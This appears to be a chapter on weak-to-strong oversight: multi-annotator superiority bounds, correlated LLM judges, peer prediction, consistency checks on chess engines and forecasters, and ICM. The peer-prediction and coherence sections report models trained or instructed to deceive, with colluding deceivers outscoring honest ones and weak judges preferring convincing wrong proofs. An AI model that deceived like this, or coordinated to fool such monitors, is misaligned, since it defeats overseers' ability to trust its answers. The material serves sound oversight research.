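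## Proofs of superiority from agreement among several judges

A single supervisor whose answers break no known rule may be right about everything, so nobody can prove that a student is better. Two supervisors who disagree can't both be right about everything, and some proofs of superiority start from that fact. These proofs rely on an assumption about how several judges err, whereas the misfit theorem relies on one about where the truth lies.

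Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, compare a student with the average annotator, a person picked at random from those who labelled the test items. They derive an upper bound on the average annotator's accuracy and a lower bound on the student's. If the student's lower bound is higher than the annotator's upper bound, the student is better than the average annotator.

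### A ceiling on the annotators' accuracy

Suppose five relatives each sort the aunt's 1,000 photographs, and any two of them agree on 81%. Suppose also that each is right with the same probability p, and that their errors are independent. Two relatives are then both right on a fraction p² of the photographs. They agree whenever both are right, so p² is at most 0.81 and p is at most 0.9.

The errors may also be related, as long as they are related in the usual direction. Xu and colleagues assume that annotators are positively correlated, so that learning that one of them is right about an item never makes it less likely that another is. With ℓᵢ for annotator i's answer and ℓ* for the label, the assumption is

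P(ℓᵢ = ℓ* | ℓⱼ = ℓ*) ≥ P(ℓᵢ = ℓ*)

This is plausible, because some photographs are easy for everyone. It follows that two annotators are both right at least as often as the product of their accuracies, and averaging over all pairs gives

average annotator's accuracy ≤ √(average agreement over all pairs)

To cover annotators of unequal accuracy, the proof also pairs each annotator with themselves, and these pairs always agree. For the five relatives, this raises the average agreement from 0.81 to 0.848 and the ceiling from 0.90 to 0.92. Xu and colleagues also use a lower, approximate ceiling that leaves these pairs out, but it can be too low. If one of two relatives is always right and the other is right half the time, they agree on half the photographs. The approximate ceiling is then 0.71, below their average accuracy of 0.75.

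There is a simpler ceiling that needs no assumption about the annotators. When two of them disagree, at most one is right. So if they agree on a share A of the items,

their average accuracy ≤ (1 + A)/2

For the five relatives this gives 0.905, lower than the 0.92 that Xu and colleagues can prove, although their formula gives a slightly tighter bound when there are many annotators. The ceiling therefore holds even if the annotators' errors are related in some unusual way, so whether the certificate is valid depends on the floor.

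### A floor under the student's accuracy

For the floor, Xu and colleagues pool the annotators' answers, for example by majority vote, and measure how often the student agrees with the pool. The student's accuracy differs from this agreement in two ways:

student's accuracy = agreement with the pool + share of items where the student is right and the pool is wrong − share where both give the same wrong answer

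An overseer can measure the agreement but neither of the other two shares. Xu and colleagues assume that where the pool is wrong, the student is at least as likely to be right as to give any particular wrong answer. With ℓ_M for the student's answer, ℓ_G for the pool's and ℓ× for any wrong answer, this is

P(ℓ_M = ℓ* | ℓ_G ≠ ℓ*) ≥ P(ℓ_M = ℓ× | ℓ_G ≠ ℓ*)

The student then corrects the pool's mistakes at least as often as it repeats them, so its accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with the pool. On yes/no items, this means the student must be right on at least half of those the pool gets wrong.

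In the version published in 2023, Xu and colleagues call this assumption "rather mild" because even random guessing satisfies it. But random guesses are unrelated to the pool's mistakes, which can't be said of the answers from a student that learned from the pool.

### The confidence score

A sample of N test items may by chance show too little agreement among the annotators or too much between the student and the pool. Xu and colleagues therefore add a margin, t_u, to the average agreement among annotators before taking the square root, and subtract another, t_l, from the student's agreement with the pool. They choose the two margins so that the floor just meets the ceiling. The student is then at least as good as the average annotator with probability at least

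confidence = 1 − e^(−2N·t_u²) − e^(−2N·t_l²)

The score accounts only for the risk of an unlucky choice of items and is calculated as if both assumptions were true. A score of 0.9999 therefore doesn't mean that the student is 99.99% likely to be better.

### Tests of the method

To test the method where they knew the answers, Xu and colleagues generated pictures of 20 to 40 coloured shapes. One task was to name the most common of three colours, and the other was to name the most common of five shapes. Ten annotators recruited online each labelled all 100 pictures in each task. They averaged 84% accuracy on colours and 54% on shapes.

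Both assumptions held. On shapes, for example, an annotator was right 58.6% of the time when another annotator was right, compared with 54.2% overall. When the pool was wrong about the shape, a weak model was right 57.9% of the time and a strong model 89.5%. These percentages match 11 and 17 out of 19 pictures, so the evidence is thin. The floors stayed below the models' true accuracy. The strong model's floor rose above the annotators' ceiling once there were more than four annotators for colours and more than six for shapes.

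Xu and colleagues then applied the method to three language tasks without independent labels. In SNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In SST-2, it classifies a sentence from a film review as positive or negative, and in SST-5 it rates the sentence on a five-point scale. The models date from 2020 or earlier and are now only of historical interest. The table gives the best model for each task, with the assumption-free ceiling calculated from the published figures.

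| | SNLI | SST-2 | SST-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | 10,000 | 1,821 | 2,210 |
| Annotators per item | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Proven ceiling for the average annotator | 0.904 | 0.960 | 0.790 |
| Approximate ceiling | 0.879 | 0.939 | 0.660 |
| Assumption-free ceiling, (1 + A)/2 | 0.886 | 0.941 | 0.718 |
| Best model's floor | 0.919 | 0.971 | 0.591 |
| Published confidence | 0.9999 | 0.62 | none |

The best models on SNLI and SST-2 score above all three ceilings, while no model scores above any of them on SST-5. But the published confidence scores are for the approximate ceilings, which aren't always valid. With the proven ceilings, the same formula gives at most about 0.71 for SNLI and less than zero for SST-2, which provides no assurance. The assumption-free ceilings raise these values to more than 0.999 for SNLI and about 0.57 for SST-2. So as far as the annotators are concerned, the SNLI result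 is sound and the SST-2 result is weak.

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that comparisons between people and models on popular language benchmarks are unfair because the benchmarks have serious flaws.

### A single supervisor, and a student that copies

The method can't certify anything with a single supervisor. A supervisor always agrees with itself, so its ceiling is 1, and no student's floor can be higher than that. Adding four supervisors that make exactly the same mistakes doesn't help, because all five agree on everything and the ceiling is still 1.

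A student that copies the pooled labels agrees with the pool on every item, so its floor is 1. Given enough items, the method will certify it as better than any group of annotators who sometimes disagree.

Suppose three of the five relatives learned from the same faulty field guide that white-capped mushrooms are edible. Of the 1,000 photographs, 300 show poisonous white-capped mushrooms. These three relatives get all 300 wrong, the other two get them right, and all five are right about the remaining 700. The majority vote is wrong on the 300, and so is a nephew who copies it.

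| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average relative | 82% |
| Majority vote | 70% |
| Nephew who copies the majority vote | 70% |

The relatives' proven ceiling is about 0.93 and the nephew's floor is 1, so the method rates him better than the average relative, with a confidence of about 0.98. He is actually worse by 12 percentage points. The relatives are positively correlated, as the ceiling requires, but the floor does not hold because he repeats all of the pool's mistakes.

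Training a student on pooled labels makes this failure more likely, because it pushes the student towards agreeing with the pool, and the method uses that agreement as a lower bound on the student's accuracy. The student may well correct random slips, which follow no pattern it could learn. But a mistake that follows a simple rule, such as trusting white caps, is easy to learn, and the student will repeat it on new photographs. Large students in OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments often began to copy their supervisor's errors as training went on. Such copying would make the proof of superiority look stronger by raising the lower bound, even as the student's accuracy fell.

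The picture tests couldn't reveal this problem. Xu and colleagues trained those models on generated pictures, apparently using the generator's own record of the shapes, so the models had no human mistakes to copy. The SNLI and SST models did learn from human labels. If the pooled SNLI labels were wrong on 5% of items, and the best model repeated nine in ten of those mistakes and corrected the rest, its accuracy would be

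0.919 + 0.005 − 0.045 = 0.879

That is below the assumption-free ceiling of 0.886, so the certificate would be void, although the model might still be better than the average annotator.

Xu and colleagues recommend collecting some true labels to check the assumptions, which they say may fail if annotators collude. The relatives' shared field guide has the same effect without collusion. Checking for copying takes many labels because only the pool's mistakes are informative. If the pool is wrong on 5% of items, an overseer needs about 400 labels to find 20 of its mistakes.

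Even when both assumptions hold, the method shows only that the student is more accurate than the average annotator. But a student trained on pooled labels has the pool as its supervisor, and a majority vote is often more accurate than the individual annotators. The method can't rule out that the pooled labels are all correct, in which case the best SNLI model was right on 91.9% of the items and its supervisor was right on all of them.

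### Judges that are language models

An overseer might replace the human annotators with language models, which are cheaper and can handle harder questions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far such judges share their errors. Across ten judges, the errors of any two had an average correlation of 0.21, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. That made the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. The usual formula for this is

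equivalent independent judges = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

where K is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation. At 0.21, even a million judges would be worth fewer than five. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, one looked significantly better only because the analysis had ignored shared errors.

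*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer to questions they both get wrong. They do so more often when both are accurate overall or come from the same developer. The floor requires a student to correct the pool's mistakes at least as often as it repeats them, but an overseer would naturally choose the most accurate models to judge a strong student, and these are the models most likely to share its mistakes.

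Agreement can still help select correct solutions. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a group of different models chose among 12 solutions that another model had written for each problem. On AIME-24, a set of competition mathematics problems, their consensus did as well as a selector with the answer key. The paper attributes this to how little the models' errors overlap. It also finds that shared errors limit what a consensus can achieve, but measuring the overlap requires labels.

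### Peer prediction

Peer prediction scores each judge by how much their answer helps someone else predict the other judges' answers. Economists developed it to encourage honesty in reports that nobody can check, such as online product reviews. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies it to language models.

In a set of slides, Qiu and colleagues introduce the idea with a puzzle. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many times does it turn? The obvious answer is 3, and the right answer is 4. Someone who knows this can often guess that other people will say 3, while someone who says 3 has no reason to expect a 4. An overseer who can't do geometry could therefore learn who knows more by asking people to predict each other's answers. (The puzzle appeared in the 1982 SAT, the American college entrance test, and the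 people who set it got it wrong.)

With language models, the method works as follows.

1. Several models, the participants, answer the same question.
2. Another model, the expert, estimates how likely one participant, the target, was to give the answer it gave. The expert may be much weaker than the participants.
3. The expert reads the answer of a different participant, the source, and estimates the probability again.
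4. The source earns a score for the change:

score = log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

If the source's answer raises the probability from 10% to 40%, the score is log 4, or about 1.39, and if it lowers the probability to 5%, the score is about −0.69. Each participant serves as the source for each of the others, and no step uses a label. The expert first sees three other questions with the participants' answers, which helps it learn how the source's answers relate to the target's.

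### What peer prediction guarantees

Qiu and colleagues prove that if everyone else is honest, no participant can raise its expected score by misreporting its answer. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. An honest source's expected score equals the mutual information between its answer and the target's, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Changing or blurring the source's answer can't increase that information.

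The theorem assumes a shared prior, meaning that all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how everyone's answers are likely to be related. Witkowski and Parkes, in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, had already called this assumption a significant obstacle to using the original method. Qiu and colleagues call it unrealistic and prove a second theorem without it. Under that theorem, honesty is approximately an equilibrium in a large enough group if the participants' and experts' beliefs come from the same population and don't vary too much.

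The theorem can require very large groups. Suppose the two constants that measure variation add up to 2, and we want to be 95% certain that nobody can gain more than 0.1 by lying. With four possible answers, the formula requires about 1,500 participants and as many experts. If answers can be any text of up to about 1,000 characters, it requires more than a million. Smaller groups may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover the main training experiment, which used four participants and one expert.

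Neither theorem shows that a participant is accurate, because neither refers to the true answer. A participant is honest if it reports its own answer, right or wrong. Suppose two cousins and their sister honestly report whether mushrooms are poisonous. The cousins judge by cap colour, while the sister uses a microscope and is always right. Half the mushrooms have white caps, half are poisonous, and the two properties are unrelated.

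| | Accuracy | Average score for predicting one cousin's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The other cousin | 50% | 0.69 |
| The sister | 100% | 0 |

Knowing one cousin's answer is enough to predict the other's, but knowing the sister's answer doesn't help predict either. Peer prediction therefore ranks the sister last, although she is the only reliable judge. She could do better with a longer answer, such as "poisonous, despite the white cap", because the expert could then guess what the cousins would say. Qiu and colleagues score whole chains of reasoning, which gives a well-informed model this opportunity. But they acknowledge in their slides that the method gives no incentive to report information that nobody else has. They suggest using a large and varied group, but describe this as "more like heuristics than robust solutions". The problem is worst for a student far ahead of everyone else, because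 much of what it knows may be unknown to the others.

The scores also can't distinguish the truth from a consistent reversal of it. If the whole family swapped the words "edible" and "poisonous", and the expert knew about the swap, each answer would predict the others as well as before. No equilibrium scores higher than honesty, but this one may score just as high.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a similar problem with a method that searches for labels a model can predict from one another. Predictability alone allows useless solutions, such as calling every statement true, which makes each label easy to predict from the rest. The method therefore also penalizes logical contradictions. This removes some bad solutions, but labels without contradictions can still be wrong.

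### Experiments with peer prediction

Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, using a model with only 135 million parameters as the expert. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, and more than retraining on grades from a judge with 7 billion parameters did. The questions came from 85 subjects, and the researchers used the labels only to measure the results. This is good evidence that the method can undo deception, but recovering old accuracy doesn't show that a model has surpassed its supervisor.

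Another experiment used a 7-billion-parameter expert to score three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Larger models tended to get higher scores. Across subjects and models, the correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.50. It was about 0.80 in mathematics, close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. An overseer who relied on the scores in general knowledge would tend to prefer the less accurate model, and would need labels to discover the error.

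Small experts were often better than large ones at telling honest participants from deceptive ones. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so it depends more on what it reads, and a misleading answer does its predictions more harm. The same reversal appears when they compare scores with the correctness of individual answers, from participants with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters:

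| Parameters of the expert or judge | Correlation of peer prediction score with correctness | Correlation of judge's grade with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that even good scores tend to correlate weakly with a right-or-wrong outcome. That explains the small correlations but not the negative ones. With the largest expert, answers with higher scores were more often wrong. Qiu and colleagues advise choosing an expert by testing several on tasks with known answers, so the method needs some labels, and the choice may not carry over to harder tasks.

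The theorems cover one participant lying alone, but not several who lie together. When Qiu and colleagues told one of four participants to deceive, a 7-billion-parameter expert gave the deceiver lower scores than the honest participants. When two or three were deceptive, the deceivers scored higher. With a much smaller expert, honest participants still scored higher when there were two deceivers, but the results were mixed when there were three.

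## Experiments with consistency checks: contradictions found and their link to accuracy

The proofs of superiority rest on assumptions that an overseer can rarely verify, so we also need to know what consistency checks find in practice and whether the models that pass them are right more often. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues tried such checks on chess engines, forecasters and models that make legal decisions. The language models they tested are long out of date, but the chess results are still useful because the engines clearly play better than the people checking them.

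### A chess engine that contradicts itself

Leela Chess Zero rates each position from −1, a certain loss for the player to move, to 1, a certain win. Fluri and colleagues let it look ahead through 400 "nodes", or possible continuations, before rating each position, which is enough for superhuman play. They took 400,000 positions from master-level games and generated another 200,000 without pawns. They compared Leela's ratings of positions that should be worth the same, such as a board without pawns and the same board turned by 90 degrees. The table shows how often the two ratings differed by more than a given amount.

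| Change that should not matter | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping White's and Black's set-ups | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

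If two ratings that should be equal differ by 0.5, at least one of them is off by 0.25 or more. The first row therefore proves an error of that size for about 180 of the 200,000 boards.

Some contradictions were much larger. Turning or mirroring the board changed Leela's estimate of the chance of winning by up to 69 percentage points. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it gave Black no chance, because the move allowed White to checkmate.

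An amateur who noticed this would be right about a position that Leela had misjudged, but would still lose to Leela. So a student can contradict itself severely and still be better than its supervisor. Fluri and colleagues also didn't ask people to rate the same boards, so there is no human figure to compare with Leela's.

Leela contradicts itself less when it searches more, but the improvement is slow. Its rating changed by more than 0.05 after 53.9% of its recommended moves with a single node, 19.5% with 400 nodes, and 6.5% with 3,200. The eightfold increase from 400 to 3,200 nodes cut failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on how large a difference counted as a failure.

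The number of contradictions found also depends on how testers search for them. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to search for positions on which Leela contradicts itself. They started with 1,000 random boards, kept those with the largest contradictions, swapped pieces between them, made small random changes, and repeated this for up to 20 generations. They gave Leela 1,600 nodes and compared the result with a random search of the same size, 50,000 boards. The genetic algorithm found differences above 0.75 on 0.09% of boards, compared with 0.01% for random search, but it found differences above 0.05 on only 8.9% of boards, compared with 15.0%.

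A tester who tried only 5,000 random boards would probably have found no difference above 0.75, and might have concluded that none existed. With breeding, the tester would have found several, but reporting their share as Leela's failure rate would have exaggerated that rate ninefold.

### Contradictions in forecasts and legal decisions

Fluri and colleagues tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on forecasting questions. They asked each question three times, took the median answer, and counted "strong" violations of consistency. A violation was strong if the probabilities for a question and its negation added up to less than 80% or more than 120%, or if the highest and lowest forecasts for four wordings of the same question were more than 20 points apart.

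| Rule | Sets of questions | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Steady change over time, as in sports records | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Bayes' rule relates the probabilities of two events, such as a party winning the US presidency and winning the popular vote. If a forecaster gives the party a 50% chance of winning the presidency, and an 80% chance of winning the popular vote if it wins the presidency, then the chance of winning both is 40%. If the forecaster also gives the party a 45% chance of winning the popular vote, then the forecaster must give it about an 89% chance of winning the presidency if it wins the popular vote, because 89% of 45% is about 40%.

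GPT-4 improved least on Bayes' rule, and Fluri and colleagues suggest that complex checks may keep exposing errors as models get better. But they took the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of 4 percentage points was enough to count as a strong violation, compared with 20 points for negation. The table therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 was five times worse at Bayes' rule than at negation.

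Chance explains only a small part of the contradictions. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo a question four times in the same words, the answers disagreed strongly in 6% of cases, compared with about 30% when they reworded the question.

Many of GPT-3.5-turbo's worst failures on negations occurred because it overlooked the word "not", or reasoned correctly about the question but then gave the probability of the opposite event. At least one of the two answers was still wrong, but the contradiction revealed little about how well the model could predict events. GPT-4 did not make this kind of mistake on the same questions.

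In the bail experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to release 1,560 suspects, using records collected by the news organisation ProPublica. Fluri and colleagues made ten altered versions of each record, some better and some worse. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model refused bail to the real suspect but granted it when the record was worse.

They think this rate is low because each record contains only a few facts, so the model can apply a simple rule to every record. The rule need not be good, since a judge who refused bail to everybody would never fail the consistency check.

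They also tested a smaller model that predicts whether a case involves a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. They reworded one fact in each of 500 cases. When they chose the fact at random, the model changed its prediction only if its original prediction was close to 50%. When they reworded the fact to which the model gave the most attention, half of its "no violation" predictions and 7% of its "violation" predictions flipped. They had to look inside the model to find that fact, which an overseer can't always do.

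### Do fewer contradictions go with fewer errors?

Forecasting is a convenient way to test whether consistency is linked to accuracy, because the correct answers become known once the events happen. Paleka and colleagues collected 242 questions from the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated another 1,000 from news articles. All the questions concerned events in the summer of 2024, after the models' training data ended.

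They built 15 forecasters by giving nine versions of language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta one or both of two prompts. One prompt asked only for a probability, and the other asked for reasoning first. They then measured how much each forecaster contradicted itself on ten kinds of check and how accurate it was.

Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and they excluded forecasters that did worse than this, which left at most 14.

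The experiments measured contradictions in two ways. The first is the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecasts. The second compares the size of a contradiction with the random noise expected if the forecaster had estimated each probability from a limited number of simulated futures. In the table, a positive correlation means that forecasters with worse contradictions also had worse Brier scores.

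| Check | Prediction sites, profit | Prediction sites, noise | News, profit | News, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability, two events | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Conditional probability, three events | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Both events happen | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Rewording | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Negation | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| At least one event happens | 0.14 | 0.24 | −0.24 | −0.31 |
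| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

The first check requires the chance that two events both happen to equal the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second if the first happens. If Argentina has a 40% chance of reaching the World Cup final and a 50% chance of winning it once there, its chance of becoming champion is 20%.

Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster could pass the negation and rewording checks by answering 50% to everything. It would fail the conditional check, because if A has a 50% chance and B has a 50% chance given A, the chance of both is 25%, not 50%. This may partly explain why conditional checks tracked accuracy better.

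The correlations are encouraging but imprecise. Even with 14 independent forecasters, a measured correlation of 0.66 would be compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9, and these forecasters weren't independent, since many pairs of them ran on the same model. The table's negative values could therefore be due to chance. But if they are real, an overseer who ranked forecasters on news questions by their negation violations would tend to choose the less accurate ones. The overseer would need the outcomes to find out which checks to rely on.

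Paleka and colleagues also warn that better models may be better at everything, including consistency. For comparison, they correlated the Brier scores with error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and got 0.55 for the questions from prediction sites and 0.38 for the news questions. By the noise measure, the ten checks together correlated more strongly with the Brier scores on both sets. They may therefore detect something beyond general ability, though the difference is uncertain with so few forecasters.

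The link may be absent on other tasks. Paleka and colleagues cite 2023 work by Harsh Raj and others, who found little or no correlation between models' consistency across rewordings of a question and their accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

The link between contradictions and accuracy can hold within one chess engine design but fail between designs. Besides Leela, Fluri and colleagues tested two versions of Stockfish, one that evaluates positions with a neural network and one that uses rules written by chess experts. To match Leela's playing strength, the neural version had to search about 81,000 nodes and the rule-based version about 4.1 million.

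| Stockfish version | Playing strength | Rating changes by over 0.5 when the sides swap | Rating changes by over 0.5 when the board turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural, 81,000 nodes | Equal to Leela | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Rule-based, 4.1 million nodes | Equal to Leela | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Rule-based, 81,000 nodes | Much weaker | 1.0% | 6.9% |

The first two versions of Stockfish play equally well, yet one contradicts itself more than four times as often. The third would lose most of its games against the first, but the two are about equally consistent on the check that swaps the sides. Fluri and colleagues conclude that consistency doesn't necessarily improve with performance across engines of different design. An overseer therefore can't safely take a student's greater consistency as evidence that it is better than its supervisor, because the two may differ in design even more than two versions of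 Stockfish do.

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 solve groups of about five related mathematics problems, sometimes honestly and sometimes with instructions to write wrong but convincing solutions. In ordinary judging, a model with only 0.6 billion parameters assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions than to the honest ones.

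Qiu and colleagues then used the same tiny model to measure how much more probable the solutions in a group became when it processed them together, and the honest groups scored higher. A weak supervisor could therefore tell honest work from deception in mathematics that it couldn't follow. But a model that sincerely applied one mistaken method to all five problems might look as coherent as an honest solver, because its errors would be more likely to fit together than five errors invented separately. The researchers describe these experiments as preliminary.

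### What happens when consistency becomes the goal

If consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate, making a forecaster more consistent might improve it. Fluri and colleagues tried this by prompting GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each question and then answer both together, so that it would reason about the same pair whichever question they asked. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations among reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and violations of Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 68.6%.

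The harm to consistency on the other checks is less certain than these percentages suggest. For rewordings, violations rose from 13 to 18 of 104 questions. When Fluri and colleagues repeated the test with a setting that makes the model's answers more random, the same prompt reduced these violations from 15 to 10 and also reduced violations of Bayes' rule. They call the result only a small bit of evidence that improving one kind of consistency doesn't improve consistency in general. They also tried a prompt meant to reduce contradictions between rewordings, without clear success.

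Paleka and colleagues used a program to adjust GPT-4o-mini's probabilities so that they were consistent. For each question, the program generates a related one, such as its negation, and asks the model for both probabilities. It then replaces them with a consistent pair, the one a bettor would use to make the largest guaranteed profit against the model's answers, and reports the new probability for the original question. The program can repeat the correction on its own corrected answers, for up to four rounds. The table gives results on the news questions after four rounds.

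| Rule enforced | Share of sets that broke this rule, before and after | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.185 |
| Negation | 43% to 9% | 0.201 |
| Rewording | 27% to 3% | 0.175 |
| Averaging over a second event | 27% to 20% | 0.173 |

(The last rule says that the chance of an event must equal the average of its chances with and without some second event, weighted by how likely the second event is.)

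Enforcing consistency between a question and its negation removed most violations of the negation check but made the forecasts less accurate. It also roughly doubled the average size of violations of the conditional check. Enforcing consistency between reworded versions of a question was just as effective against violations of the rewording check, but made the forecasts slightly more accurate. The number of contradictions removed is therefore a poor predictor of the change in accuracy. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method does not reliably improve accuracy.

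This result doesn't contradict the theorem that the nearest coherent answers have lower error than incoherent ones whatever happens. The theorem concerns the total error on a question and its negation, while Paleka and colleagues scored only the original question. Suppose a model gives an event a 10% chance and its negation 60%. Their method changes these to about 21% and 79%. If the event doesn't happen, the total squared error falls because the error on the negation drops from 0.16 to about 0.05. But the error on the original question, the one people want answered, rises from 0.01 to about 0.05. This effect could explain the result if GPT-4o-mini handled negated questions worse than plain ones.

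The experiments covered only a few of the checks because the number of model calls multiplies with each round of corrections. Applying all ten checks once takes 49 calls per question, and applying them four times over would have cost about $2,500 per question, even with a cheap model.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports a more successful attempt. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere wanted to train a model on a task without any labels, so they had the model produce its own and looked for a set of labels that fitted together. They call the method Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It gives each set of labels a score:

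score = α × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label, given all the others) − number of contradictions

The first part is high if the model could easily guess any label from the rest, and α sets how much this counts. The contradictions come from very simple rules, such as that two different answers to the same sum can't both be correct. Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

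1. It gives random labels to about eight items.
2. It picks another item, or one it has already labelled, and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent alternatives and takes the pair with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it usually rejects the change, and does so more often as the search goes on.

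The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the labels it had found. They used versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters for the mathematics task and 70 billion for the others.

| Task | Accuracy after training on ICM's labels | Accuracy after training on other labels | Where the answers for marking came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (true labels) | Published solutions, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet comparing the steps |
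| Is this answer from TruthfulQA true? | 90.9% | 92.0% (true labels) | The benchmark's answer key |
| Which of two chatbot replies is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's judgments) | Majority vote of four people |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (true labels) | What the bloggers said about themselves |

The results were so close to those from true labels that the researchers suspected they had trained on the labels by accident. They deleted the labels from the data file and ran the method again. One of the researchers also reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model.

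The blog task is the closest to the aunt's situation. Five people who tried it got only 60% of the test pairs right, so the student was far better than a supervisor of their ability would have been. Their answers were perfectly consistent, so no consistency check could have shown that the student was better. The researchers could tell that the student was better only because the bloggers had stated their gender.

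In a larger test, the researchers trained a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using 5,000 pairs of replies labelled by ICM. They used a reward model to score its replies against those of an assistant trained on Anthropic's human labels. The two were level on average, but the assistant trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding, possibly because human labels are especially good in those subjects. The comparison relied on the reward model's scores instead of true answers, so it is only as trustworthy as that model.

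ICM fails when the right answer depends on something the model has no reason to consider. To show this, the researchers invented a person who prefers any poem that contains the word "sun" and asked the model to judge which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing. Its labels may well have been consistent with each other, but based on an ordinary idea of good poetry instead of this person's preference.

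Consistency alone achieves little, as an older method shows. Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and others published in 2022, looks inside a model for a signal that, like truth, takes opposite values for a statement and its negation. It reached 67% on the mathematics task, 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on the chatbot replies. These figures overstate what the method can do without labels, because it doesn't determine which end of the signal means "true". The researchers tried both and reported the better one, a choice that requires labels. Other prominent features of a text can also take opposite values in this way, so the signal may have nothing to do with truth.

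### When coherence should lead to the truth

Qiu and colleagues offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a pretrained model assigns to the whole set:

coherence = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ given a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ given a₁ and a₂) + …

ICM's score is a close relative, in which the model predicts each answer from all the others and not just from the earlier ones.

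In their example, a model must predict which sauce a diner uses on a burger and which on French fries. It estimates that 30% of diners use mayonnaise on both. The rest use mustard or something else on the burger, and ketchup or something else on the fries, with each of the four combinations at 17.5%. Mustard on the burger and ketchup on the fries are each more popular than mayonnaise, at 35% against 30%. But mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair of answers, so it has the highest coherence.

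The example also shows that the most coherent answers aren't always those with the fewest expected errors. For a random diner, the mayonnaise pair has a 30% chance of being entirely right, against 17.5% for mustard and ketchup. But it averages only 0.6 correct answers out of two, while mustard and ketchup average 0.7. Superiority depends on error rates, so maximising coherence could make a student worse by that standard even if the model's probabilities are perfectly accurate.

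The theory also connects coherence with accuracy through labels. The more coherent a set of answers is, the fewer bits a computer needs to store it, because a predictable pattern takes little space. Qiu and colleagues prove that if b is this number of bits and N items have labels, chosen at random, then with probability at least 1 − δ

gap between accuracy on the labelled items and accuracy on all items ≤ √((2b + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

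Suppose the answers take 100 bits and we want 95% confidence. With 1,000 labels, the accuracy on all items is within about 32 percentage points of the accuracy on the labelled ones, and with 10,000 labels, within about 10. An ordinary test with 1,000 fresh labels would estimate it to within about 4 points. The theorem's advantage is that it still holds if somebody picked the answers because they matched those same labels well. Without labels, it guarantees nothing about accuracy, however coherent the answers are.

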